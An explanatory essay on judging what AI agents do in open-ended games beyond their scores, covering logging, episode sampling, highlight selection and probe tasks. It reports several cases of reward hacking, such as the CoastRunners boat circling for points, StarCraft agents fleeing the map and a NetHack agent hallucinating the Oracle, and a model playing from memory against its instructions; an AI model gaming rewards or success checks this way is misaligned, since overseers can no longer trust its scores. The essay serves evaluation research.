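# Judging what AI agents do in open-ended games, and how this complements their scores

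## Why a game score does not say what an agent did

AI researchers often use computer games to train and test agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe an environment and choose actions in it. They usually report the results as scores. Many also watch replays, read game logs and describe what the agent did and how. This is called qualitative assessment, and it sometimes gives a very different picture from the score.

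The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around it, though most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the points would reflect racing well enough, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. On average, the agent scored about 20 percent higher than human players. But in the video, the boat circles in an isolated lagoon instead of racing, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappear. Along the way it catches fire, crashes into other boats and travels the wrong way up the track.

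The score correctly counted the points the agent collected, but someone who saw only the benchmark results would have thought the agent was a better racer than a person.

### Agents, rewards and harnesses

The boat's behaviour came from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy so that the agent collects more reward over the long run. The policy is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into its next action. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and its trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions.

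DeepMind (2020) attributes the circling to a problem with shaping rewards, which are given for steps on the way to a goal. These rewards make learning easier, but they can also change which policy is best. They avoid this when they are "potential-based", which roughly means that each reward equals the change in some fixed measure of progress. A boat that gains reward by moving forward then loses the same amount when it comes back, so a closed loop earns nothing. In CoastRunners, the targets reappeared and the boat kept its points, so it could earn many points by circling.

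A language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a model trained mainly on text, often with no special training on the game it is playing. The model receives a screenshot or a written description of the game, reasons in words, and then calls a tool such as "press these buttons". The software around the model, called the harness, feeds in the game state, stores the model's notes and carries out its actions. Some harnesses give the model only pictures, while others read the player's coordinates from the game's memory or plan routes for it, so a result depends on both the model and the harness. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 played Pokémon Red in 2026, its harness let it queue longer strings of button presses in a single turn than before. One reader of *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a write-up of that run, pointed out that this made its step count hard to compare with those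 of earlier models.

Many of these games are open-ended, meaning they allow many goals or strategies and have no short list of correct moves. Minecraft sets no single goal for the player. Civilization VI, a strategy game about building an empire, has six ways to win.

### How thousands of decisions become one number

An aggregate score is one number that summarises performance over many steps, episodes or tasks. In the simplest case, the researcher adds up the rewards in each episode, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, and averages the sums over all episodes. Adding the rewards keeps only their total, so the score does not show which actions earned the points or in what order.

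A toy version of the boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, makes the loss easy to calculate. Eight squares form a loop around a central block, and the middle square on each side has an arrow pointing clockwise. Under the rules given in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point for every move. A full lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. An agent that repeatedly steps onto one arrow and back off earns 3 − 2 = 1 point for each pair of moves, which is also 4 points every eight moves. Over an episode of 200 moves, both agents score exactly 100. The environment also keeps a second tally, hidden from the agent, that follows what the designers intended, and this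 tally stays at zero for the agent that steps back and forth.

In a full-sized game, a score can leave out far more of what an agent did. One game of Civilization VI can last over 300 turns and take thousands of tool calls. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) notes that outcome measures compress hundreds of decisions and obscure differences in behaviour between agents.

A single average also can't show how play changes over time. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared people with language models in games against simple bots. The strongest models won more often than people overall, but win rates plotted over the course of play showed that these models found the pattern in a bot's moves sooner, and that people ended up winning at a similar rate once they had found it too. The win rate of one weaker model, GPT OSS 120B, fell as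 play went on.

### Three questions

People who inspect an agent's play want to know what it did, what strategy it used, and whether its designers wanted that behavior. The CoastRunners agent hit the same three targets over and over by timing its circles to match their reappearance, and its designers did not want it to play this way.

In a simple enough game, the score can be almost enough to answer all three questions. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) give the example of Pong in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. There is really only one way to do well at Pong, so a high score is good evidence that the agent returns the ball consistently. That inference fails when there are several ways to get a good-enough score, as in the foraging world they built for their own agents.

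Even a score that gives points only for the real goal, such as winning, can fail to show whether the designers got what they wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, most of them newly told by the researchers involved. In one, Jakob Foerster recalls early experiments on a StarCraft II benchmark where separate agents each control one unit in a small battle. The team had added no shaping rewards. The rewards went up and training seemed to be on course, but when the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. The score was rising because the game's built-in AI, a fairly good fighter, then took over and fought for them.

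So in an open-ended game, a reader cannot reliably answer any of the three questions from a score alone. The score does measure how much the agent achieved under the scoring rule as written, over every episode played, which nobody can learn from watching a handful of replays.

### From Atari to Civilization

In the mid-2010s, DeepMind's Deep Q-Networks learned to play Atari games from screen pixels, and the videos were a large part of their appeal. In a famous Breakout video, the agent tunnels through one side of the wall and lets the ball bounce around behind it. The footage matched the score, since the point of Breakout is to clear bricks. CoastRunners, in 2016, was an early and public case where the footage did not match the score.

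OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, published in 2020, were interesting mostly for how they behaved. Two teams trained against each other in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the hiders learned to block the entrances to their rooms, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. Later the seekers exploited a quirk of the simulated physics to "surf" on top of boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps through the edge of the arena. In an early version with no outer boundary, the hiders had picked up a wall and run away behind it endlessly. A win rate would not have distinguished wins achieved by building a good shelter from wins achieved by exploiting a physics bug.

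DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports training agents in XLand on roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 simulated worlds. DeepMind judged that averaging reward across the test tasks would hide real differences between the tasks, so it reported the spread of scores instead. It also described how the agents played, partly using tasks its researchers had designed by hand. The agents often seemed to lack a worked-out plan. They moved objects around until they got a reward, and sometimes used objects as ramps.

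OpenAI's 2022 Minecraft agents learned first from videos of people playing and then by reinforcement learning. According to Dharna and colleagues, one version found a flaw in the display during the second stage. If it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared among its possessions without having been made. The reward function counted the item even though the agent could not use it, and the researchers suspected that this was the main reason that version never made a pickaxe. Another version, whose earlier training had concentrated on the opening minutes of human games, did not exploit the flaw. In 2023, a system called Voyager had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing code.

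Pokémon drew the largest audience. In early 2025, Anthropic began streaming its model Claude's attempts to play Pokémon Red. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reported that Claude had failed to finish the game in any of several runs, but that the project's lead developer, David Hershey, still considered it a success because he had wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 with a more helpful harness, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished Red in May 2026. A month later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced that Fable 5 had completed Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots.

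Now that models can finish the game, finishing no longer distinguishes them well, and much of the interest has moved to how they get there. The earlier Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 reasoning steps in a single office building, after needing 29,000 for everything before it. It needed a key card lying on the floor to progress, and viewers could see that it kept overlooking items on the ground or dismissing them as worthless.

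### Two opposed worries

A score can hide how an agent earned it, and this problem may get worse as agents improve. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for NetHack, a dungeon game that is hard for AI. Its task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, and it succeeded 40 percent of the time where earlier methods had often failed. The trajectories showed that it stayed on the first level and looked for a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. A hallucinating player sees every monster change its appearance at each step, so sooner or later one nearby would look like the Oracle. The program that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored the game more thoroughly.

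The opposite worry is that people who watch an agent will describe what it did wrongly. Even careful researchers have made factual mistakes about CoastRunners, a famous case with a public video, though the mistakes don't change its lesson. *AI Finds A Way* calls CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI was writing about games run through Universe, its own training software. DeepMind describes a shaping reward given to the agent, but in OpenAI's account the points were the game's own.

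It is easier to tell that an agent got stuck than why. Before Opus 4.7, Claude models got stuck for months on a cave puzzle in Pokémon Red that requires the player to push boulders onto floor switches. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes this to Opus 4.6 being unable to see the switch. A reader who had followed the same stream disagreed, reporting that the model often noticed an odd-looking tile and even suggested that it might be a switch, but then dismissed it as decoration or got distracted. On this view, the problem was mostly reasoning. The two explanations call for different fixes, but the number of steps spent in the cave is consistent with both. The reader's explanation is better supported because it rests on what the model wrote as it played.

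Claims about plans and intentions are even less certain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that an agent heading towards food might have planned its route, might be deciding moment by moment from memory, or might be following a simple rule of thumb, and that we can rarely tell which from behaviour alone. DeepMind was similarly careful about XLand, where much of the agents' behaviour looked accidental but happened consistently.

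Accounts of language models also go out of date quickly. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* notes that many of the conclusions in an earlier write-up of the same model's play were outdated by events within two months.

Sometimes an agent's logs contradict an explanation that its score seemed to confirm. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (July 2026), the hobbyist blogger qingze built a bare harness that gave Fable 5 only a screenshot and its own notes each turn. The model won its first gym badge in 1,785 turns, and qingze was ready to publish this as confirmation that it could play by sight. But the logs showed that the model had written down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect 141 turns before the game gave it the item, despite an instruction to ignore anything it remembered about Pokémon. It was playing at least partly from memory.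 How much that memory contributed is difficult to judge because the logs contain only summaries of the model's reasoning. *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze's follow-up, used the same model and harness with a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026 that the model could not recite.

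## Deciding what to record and which episodes to watch

qingze could tell that Fable 5 was partly remembering Pokémon because the harness had stored what the model wrote each turn. Footage of the same run would have shown the character going to the right city and talking to the right people, which is also what skilled play looks like. Researchers therefore have to decide what to store before an episode starts. Later, when they have more episodes than anyone has time to watch, they have to decide which ones to open.

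### What a log has to contain

A good log lets a reader reconstruct the episode step by step, including what the agent could see at each point and whether a person intervened.

For an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, a short record can be enough to reproduce an episode. Many games draw their chance events from a random seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence in advance. If nothing else varies, the same game version, seed and list of actions reproduce the episode exactly, so a researcher can return years later and measure something nobody thought of at the time. Language models are harder to rerun because a company may change or withdraw a model, and the same input often produces different answers. The log therefore has to include the model's answers.

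| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Game | Title, edition, version and settings, with the random seed or a saved starting state |
| Model | Exact version, reasoning-effort setting, any compression of its weights |
| Harness | Code version, instructions to the model, tools, rules for what it remembers, and the time of every change |
| Observations | The screenshot or text exactly as the agent received it, including any added labels |
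| Actions | Every button press or command, numbered by step |
| Tool calls | The input and output of each call, including calls to helper models |
| The agent's text | Messages, notes and files, plus its reasoning where the provider releases it |
| Human intervention | What the person did, when and why |

A model's name often isn't enough to identify what played. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system built on an openly available language model, which Frieder pruned and compressed to fit limited hardware. In one submission, the system switched to differently trained weights after six hours, so two games could have had different players. The agents also kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which survived when the model's working memory filled up. A reader with only the agents' messages would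 miss much of what they had learned. Frieder's recorder stores the exact sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and the model's probabilities for its own choices.

The log also needs to mark what was still in the model's context at each step. A complete transcript can mislead readers because it shows them history that the model may no longer have had.

### One model, two harnesses

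The clearest demonstration comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The games are less open-ended than Minecraft or Civilization because their rules and goals are fixed, but the agent still has to explore and remember.

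The *Results* table from ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00 percent in November 2026. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got this score in one setup and 70.3 percent in another. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work.

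The choice of harness changes which model comes first. In the results table, GPT-6.2 ranks above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 97.72 percent. On the Standard harness, according to Faisal, Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent. The table doesn't name the harness behind each score, but its 97.46 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapter score that Faisal gives. On the Standard harness, Argon scored 49.8 percent.

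The harness can also mislead someone who ignores the scores and watches the play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an investigation into an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8 percent. When OpenAI's researchers looked at some of its attempts, the model did not seem very bright. It spent a long time on each action and made little progress. Then they found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also began deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

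OpenAI built a version of the harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced about a sixth as much text and spent less time thinking before each move. Someone watching the original attempts could have accurately described the model's play as slow and forgetful, but the harness caused much of the problem.

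OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, and the settings it recommended are part of its own product. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, since a researcher comparing models wants them to play under the same conditions, while a customer may care more about how each model performs with the memory system its maker designed for it.

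By September, ARC Prize was testing both on the Standard harness and with the adapter. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both sets of scores and commits the organisation to labelling and publishing both kinds of result from then on. The model's reasoning setting affected its scores much more on the Standard harness, where they ran from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum, with 35.2 percent when reasoning was off. With the adapter, every setting scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent.

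The adapter makes the model harder to inspect because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning the adapter preserves. The model's visible notes are easier to study. GPT-6 Astra developed a compact shorthand for them. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in a fixed order. ARC Prize published such examples with the name of the game and the frame number, so readers can check the interpretation against the replay.

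### How many episodes to watch

The simplest way to choose episodes from the logs is at random. Every episode then has the same chance of selection, so the share of watched episodes that contain a behaviour is a fair estimate of how common it is. However, finding rare behaviour this way requires watching many episodes.

Suppose an agent does something strange in 2 percent of episodes. The chance that one random episode does not contain it is 0.98, and the chance that n episodes all lack it is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, that second number has to fall to 0.05 or below:

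n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

So a researcher needs 149 episodes and should expect to see the behaviour only about three times in them. With 30 episodes, the chance of seeing it at all is about 45 percent.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the rate of a behaviour that a researcher never sees. If the behaviour happens at rate p, the chance of seeing none of it in 30 episodes is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.095, so the 95 percent upper bound is about 9.5 percent. At any higher rate, the researcher would have seen the behaviour at least once more than 95 percent of the time.

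| Random episodes watched | Chance of seeing a 2% behaviour | Upper bound on the rate if none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 30 | 45% | 9.5% |
| 149 | 95% | 2% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1% |

These figures assume that the episodes are independent and that the behaviour is equally likely in each. Game experiments can easily break these assumptions. If the game and the agent are both deterministic, rerunning the same seed produces the same episode. An agent that keeps notes between runs can carry a bad habit from one run to the next. During training, the agent changes, so the chance of the behaviour may change too.

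When behaviour depends heavily on the level, repeated attempts at the same level provide less evidence than the same number of independent episodes. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes in each group and ρ measures how alike they are. For 150 episodes made up of ten attempts at each of 15 levels, with ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so they provide as much evidence as about 27 independent episodes. If the behaviour appeared in none of them, the upper bound on its rate would be roughly 10 percent instead of 2. Steps within one episode are usually even more alike, so a Pokémon run of 100,000 steps still counts as one run.

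The calculation also assumes that the viewer notices the behaviour whenever it occurs. A viewer who catches it four times out of five would need 186 episodes instead of 149. A language model can read every log, which removes the sampling problem, but it can also miss the behaviour.

### Random, stratified and extreme episodes

Using scores to choose which episodes to watch often works better than choosing purely at random. In stratified sampling, researchers divide the episodes into score bands and draw some at random from each.

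Suppose an exploit appears in 20 of 1,000 episodes, all among the 100 highest scores. The overall rate is 2 percent, but the rate among those 100 is 20 percent, so watching 14 of them at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding the exploit. This pattern is realistic. The StarCraft agents that ran off the map and the NetHack agent that ate the mold were rewarded for that behaviour, so high-scoring episodes were a good place to look. Sampling from the top scores has no such advantage if the behaviour is unrelated to the score.

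The researcher must then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 3 of the 15 episodes sampled from the top band of 100 contain an exploit, and none of the 15 sampled from the other 900 do. The raw rate is 3 in 30, or 10%. Weighting each band by its share of all episodes gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0% = 2%.

Watching only the few best and worst episodes takes even less work and is often a sensible first step. The best may reveal an exploit, and the worst a crash, a loop or a broken tool. But these episodes reveal very little about ordinary play, and chance plays a large part in which episodes score highest or lowest. Evaluators can't use them to estimate how common anything is.

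### Finding the moments that matter

An episode can last for hours, and most of it may be walking. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a way to choose short clips automatically for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It relies on action values, which many of these agents already calculate. The action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and plays as usual afterwards. The importance of a situation is the gap between its best and worst actions:

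I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

For an agent playing Pac-Man in an empty corridor, going left might be worth 50 points and going right 49, so the importance is 1. With a ghost next to it, running away might be worth 60 and moving into the ghost 5, so the importance is 55. The algorithm calculates this number at every step as the agent plays. It keeps a fixed number of the most important moments, each with some of the play around it, and leaves a minimum distance between them so that the clips don't all come from one chase. A second version also compares each new moment with those already chosen, to avoid filling the summary with near-identical scenes.

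Amir and Amir tested the summaries on people, using Pac-Man agents of different ability. Participants judged the agents' abilities more accurately from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from baseline summaries, and preferred the HIGHLIGHTS clips. This is good evidence that the method helps people tell a strong agent from a weak one. The study doesn't establish that the clips help people explain why an agent plays as it does, which is harder.

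One weakness of the formula is that a single terrible option is enough to make a situation look important, even if the agent always avoids it easily. The summary of an agent walking along a cliff would be mostly clips of the cliff. A more serious weakness is that the values are the agent's own estimates. If it has never learned that a key opens the exit, it may value picking up the key and walking past it about equally, and the algorithm will then leave out the moment that explains why it got stuck. And since the clips are chosen for being unusual, a viewer can't infer from them how often anything happens.

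Most language-model agents don't calculate action values, so researchers need a substitute. One option is to use the probabilities of the model's possible actions, which a recorder like Frieder's could help to supply, and look for moments when two actions were almost equally likely. This works less well for models that reason before they act, because the reasoning has usually settled the choice by the time the model outputs its action, so the probability of that action will be close to 1. It is more informative to rerun the whole turn several times and check whether the model's actions differ. This still measures how uncertain the model is, not how much the decision matters. For example, Opus 4.5 could walk past a key card in Pokémon without any apparent uncertainty.

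A closer substitute is to branch the game. The researcher restores a saved state, forces a different action in each copy, lets the agent play on and compares the results. This estimates the same thing as an action value, and it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. But testing five actions with 20 continuations each takes 100 continuations for a single moment, and the researcher has to restore the model's notes and conversation along with the game.

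Simple markers take much less work. A program can flag a completed level, a tool error, a rewritten plan or a long stretch without progress. It would easily have flagged Opus 4.5's delay at the office building. A person can use these flags to decide where to start watching, though a decisive mistake may have happened long before the agent visibly got stuck.

### Highlight videos

Published clips are also a selected sample, often chosen to make a point. OpenAI's article on ARC-AGI-3 opens with a video of GPT-5.6 Sol playing one game in two harnesses. In OpenAI's harness, the model solves all six levels, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI also reports in the article that the model scored 38.3 percent across the public games. Someone who saw only the video could easily expect a much higher score.

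The article also links to a clip in which the model wins a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The win shows that the model can beat such a challenge, probably without relying on memory of that exact game. One win isn't enough to estimate how often the model succeeds.

### The Pokémon runs

Anyone could watch the 2025 Pokémon streams from start to finish, so they seem to avoid this problem. But each was a single run, and conditions differed between streams in almost every respect that a log should cover.

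In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly twice as far through Pokémon Blue as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was through the nearly identical Pokémon Red, after about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* argued that this didn't settle whether Gemini was the better player. Each model got labelled screenshots, information from the game's memory, a way to store notes, help with finding routes and a second copy of itself to criticise its play. But Gemini's labels were more detailed, and it also got a text map, which was a considerable advantage because both models were bad at reading the screen.

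Readers disagreed about whether Claude or Gemini had the better route-finding tool. The article described Claude's as arguably better because it could walk the character to any valid position the model chose on the screen. One commenter replied that Gemini's could cross half a map at once, while Claude's stopped at the edge of the screen and the model had to find its own way around walls. The disagreement was hard to resolve because neither harness was fully public.

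Gemini's harness also changed during the run, because its developer, Joel Z, who was not affiliated with Google, was still building it. On April 14 he added a helper for finding routes, which enabled Gemini to get through a maze in the Rocket Hideout. He had earlier told Gemini to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but it had left anyway. He also told it that it needed to talk to one character twice to get a key. The stream's counters were off for roughly the first 48 hours, so the figure of 68,000 actions is too low by an unknown amount.

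Joel Z was open about all this and asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark. When someone asked why Gemini was doing so much better, he credited the harness. A commenter on the article objected that nobody had claimed the test was rigorous, and that getting so far with fairly light help was an achievement anyway. That's fair, but getting that far with this harness doesn't show that Gemini is the better player.

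Luck was the other difficulty. Gemini failed one section because its bag happened to be full when it needed to accept an item, and the time Claude took to leave the same cave varied widely between attempts. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimated that a proper comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and by then there would be new models. The same caution applies to claims about temperament, such as the "agent panic" reported in Gemini's run.

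The runs of 2026 are easier to compare in one way. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only harness, on a public stream called GPT_Plays_Pokemon, and Anthropic's Fable 5 finished the same game from screenshots alone, so neither model had the game's memory read out to it. But "vision-only" doesn't specify how much of the model's earlier reasoning the harness keeps, which made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. Step counts are also still hard to compare, as they were for Opus 4.7. qingze's comparison was better controlled, since only the game changed.

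To compare two models properly, a researcher would run each at least ten times in the same harness, from the same saved game. Even then, a habit that never appeared in one model's ten runs could occur in about a quarter of its games.

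## Building test situations that a person can interpret

An agent's habit can stay hidden through dozens of replays because the situation that triggers it rarely comes up. Researchers can instead build that situation and start the agent in it. DeepMind's researchers called such tests probe tasks. A good probe task makes a single behaviour easy to see by removing most other possible explanations for the outcome.

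### Why generated tasks are hard to read

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), the technical paper on the XLand agents, explains why DeepMind needed probes. A program assembled each XLand task from a 3D world, a goal for each player and a choice of other players. The main test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. Goals in this set had up to three options, each with up to three conditions.

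The same goal can require very different abilities in different worlds. If the goal is to be near a purple ball and the agent starts next to it, the agent only has to stand still. If the ball is out of sight, the agent has to search for it, and if the ball is rolling, the agent may have to intercept it. A good result on one generated task is therefore weak evidence of what the agent can do. Stooke and colleagues found it hard to know what challenge any one task posed. Watching the replay doesn't help much if the viewer doesn't know what the task was testing.

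Random episodes also leave out most unusual situations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) makes this point about agents trained to play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and proposes small tests modelled on software unit tests. Results on these tests did not correlate strongly with average reward. Training with more varied situations improved the test results but lowered the average reward, so choosing agents by reward alone could have favoured less robust ones.

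### From a named behaviour to a test

The first step is to name a behaviour narrowly enough that a test could show the agent lacks it. "Goes to the right cube after losing sight of it" is specific enough to test, unlike "good memory".

The researcher then builds a situation in which an agent with this behaviour would act differently from one without it. In DeepMind's test, the agent starts with a yellow cube in view on the left and a black cube on the right. To reach either cube, it has to choose a path from which it can't see them. The task has two versions, one for each target cube, so an agent that always turns left would pass one and fail the other.

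Before running the test, the researcher writes down what would count as evidence for or against the behaviour, and how to handle unclear cases, such as an agent that starts down the wrong path and turns back. Otherwise, the researcher can easily treat whatever the agent does as evidence for the behaviour.

Finally, the researcher runs the test many times, because an agent that guesses will take the right path half the time. Such an agent has about a 17 percent chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, but less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting at least 70 out of 100 right. DeepMind's published table shows only whether the agent ever earned a reward in each task. The agent did so in both versions of the cube test, but an agent that guessed would probably also do so within a few tries.

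A probe measures how often an agent shows a behaviour once it is in the situation, not how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary play. If the behaviour appears in 60 percent of probe runs, and the situation arises in 2 percent of ordinary games, the behaviour should occur in about 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 percent of ordinary games. This estimate assumes that the built situation resembles the ones that arise naturally.

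The smallest test situation is a single decision. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) gives language models 480 positions from the board game Ludo, each with one trade-off, and compares their choices with those of a program that searches a couple of moves ahead. All six models agreed with the program on 40 to 46 percent of positions, but they differed by type of decision. When a model could either capture an opponent's piece or bring its own piece home, DeepSeek-Chat always captured and never matched the program, though it matched 88 percent of the time on decisions about bringing new pieces into play. Claude 3.5 Haiku did the opposite, matching the program on 88 percent of decisions about bringing a piece home and 5 percent of those about new pieces. These are old models, and the program beat a simple greedy player in only 59 percent of games, so disagreeing with it isn't always a mistake,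 but the results still show a clear difference in style.

A test situation for a language model includes its wording. Jain and Kumar also presented identical boards with either a neutral history or a history of conflict between the players, and the models' choices changed with the history. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) describes a more general way to check for this, using three games with the same stages, number of locations and types of action but different stories. In one, the agent traces a disease, and in another, it handles a technical support ticket. If the agent investigates differently in these two games, the researcher should not describe either style as the agent's general way of investigating.

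### XLand's hand-authored tasks

DeepMind's researchers wrote 42 probe tasks and kept them out of training. Some were familiar games such as capture the flag and king of the hill. Others tested a physical skill, such as crossing a gap, or a response to another player, such as leading a follower to a particular floor.

Stooke and colleagues used some of these tasks to compare the final agents of the fourth and fifth generations. Each generation began by partly imitating the best agent from the one before.

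| Task | Fourth generation | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Reaches the opponent's cube, but often struggles to find its way back or gets tagged and returned to its starting place | Usually finds its way back with the cube |
| Hide and seek, as hider | Moves somewhat randomly, with abrupt turns | Moves away from the seeker, often up a ramp and to the far side of a platform |
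| Hide and seek, as seeker | Finds the hider, then stands still while it is in view | Keeps following the hider and rarely loses sight of it |
| Stop rolling | Lifts the ball and lets it drop | Throws the ball up the slope and blocks it with its body, often pinning it against a wall |

The "stop rolling" task is the easiest to interpret. A ball starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns a reward at every step when the ball is neither touching the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. The fourth-generation agent earned its reward in the brief moments when the ball was falling, which satisfied the rule without stopping the ball. The fifth-generation agent often found a position where the ball stayed on the slope, and then scored for the rest of the episode without moving.

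In another task, a version of rock-paper-scissors, each player earns points for holding a coloured ball that the opponent's ball doesn't beat. The opponent always went for the yellow ball, which the purple ball beats. The fifth-generation agent scored by stealing the yellow ball and keeping it away from the opponent. Neither generation deliberately looked for the purple ball. Someone who saw only the reward might have concluded that the agent had learned which colour beats which.

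These comparisons are useful descriptions, but they use words like "often" and "usually" without counts, so it is hard to judge how consistent the differences were.

The agent never earned a reward in six of the 42 tasks. In one of them, it had to lead another player, who followed it around, to a target floor. Stooke and colleagues attributed the failure to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to work out how another player will react. That may be right, but the agent couldn't see the other player's goal, so it would have had to experiment to discover that the player would follow it, and perhaps it never did. After about 30 minutes of extra training on an easy version of this task, it succeeded consistently. The original failure is therefore good evidence of what the agent did without practice, but not of what it could learn.

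### Three episodes in detail

Stooke and colleagues also examined three episodes second by second, alongside the agent's running prediction of its future reward.

In one test situation, the agent could choose between three goals. It could see a black pyramid and an orange floor, and one goal was to put the pyramid on that floor. About 2.5 seconds in, a yellow ball came into view. The agent's predicted reward for another goal, putting the pyramid near the ball, rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid there instead. Because the network makes a separate prediction for each goal and these predictions influence its actions, they are better evidence that the agent switched goals than its path alone, which might have been wandering.

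In another episode, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that could not occur in training. The agent moved around and started throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it.

The paper gives two possible readings of the throwing. The agent may have been "looking for a ramp hidden underneath" the objects, or it may have been following a general habit of "trying to increase the entropy of the environment" (roughly, its disorder) when it didn't know what to do. On both readings, the agent had no plan to build a ramp when it started throwing. But it seems to have recognised the solution after stumbling on it, because it froze the slab where it was useful, and its predicted reward jumped once the slab and the pyramid were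 both in view.

DeepMind's summary of the work includes clips of the agents reaching the pyramid in several ways, so their success wasn't a single lucky throw. But the clips don't show how many attempts failed. The technical paper reports that the agent failed in worlds where it had to build several ramps, and its results table lists "Tool Use Climb 1" among the tasks where the agent never earned a reward.

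The last episode was a puzzle with three cubes. The agent had to put the black and yellow cubes near the purple one but not near each other, so the purple cube had to go in the middle. The agent kept gathering, looking at and rearranging the cubes until it got them right after about 50 seconds, and then it stopped.

It matters that the agent stopped, because it never sees its reward while playing. It had to recognise from the image that the cubes were now in the right places, or at least respond to something correlated with that. Stooke and colleagues' analysis of the network supports this, since they could tell from its activity, with at least 80 percent accuracy, whether the agent was in a rewarding state. But the agent's predicted reward stayed uncertain after it stopped. The behaviour fits trial and error with a check at the end better than it fits solving the puzzle in advance.

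### What repeated probes add to a video

A video of one episode also can't show whether a behaviour grew during training or depends on the other player. To study this, Stooke and colleagues took 13 checkpoints, copies of the fifth-generation agent saved every 10 billion training steps. They played each checkpoint against itself and every other, for 13 × 13 = 169 pairings.

The main text gives 1,000 worlds for each pairing. According to the appendix, this was true for hide and seek and a version of Chicken, with one episode per world, but a third probe, on avoiding conflict, used 1,000 episodes in a single world. With 1,000 independent episodes, the margin of error on a rate is at most about 3 percentage points.

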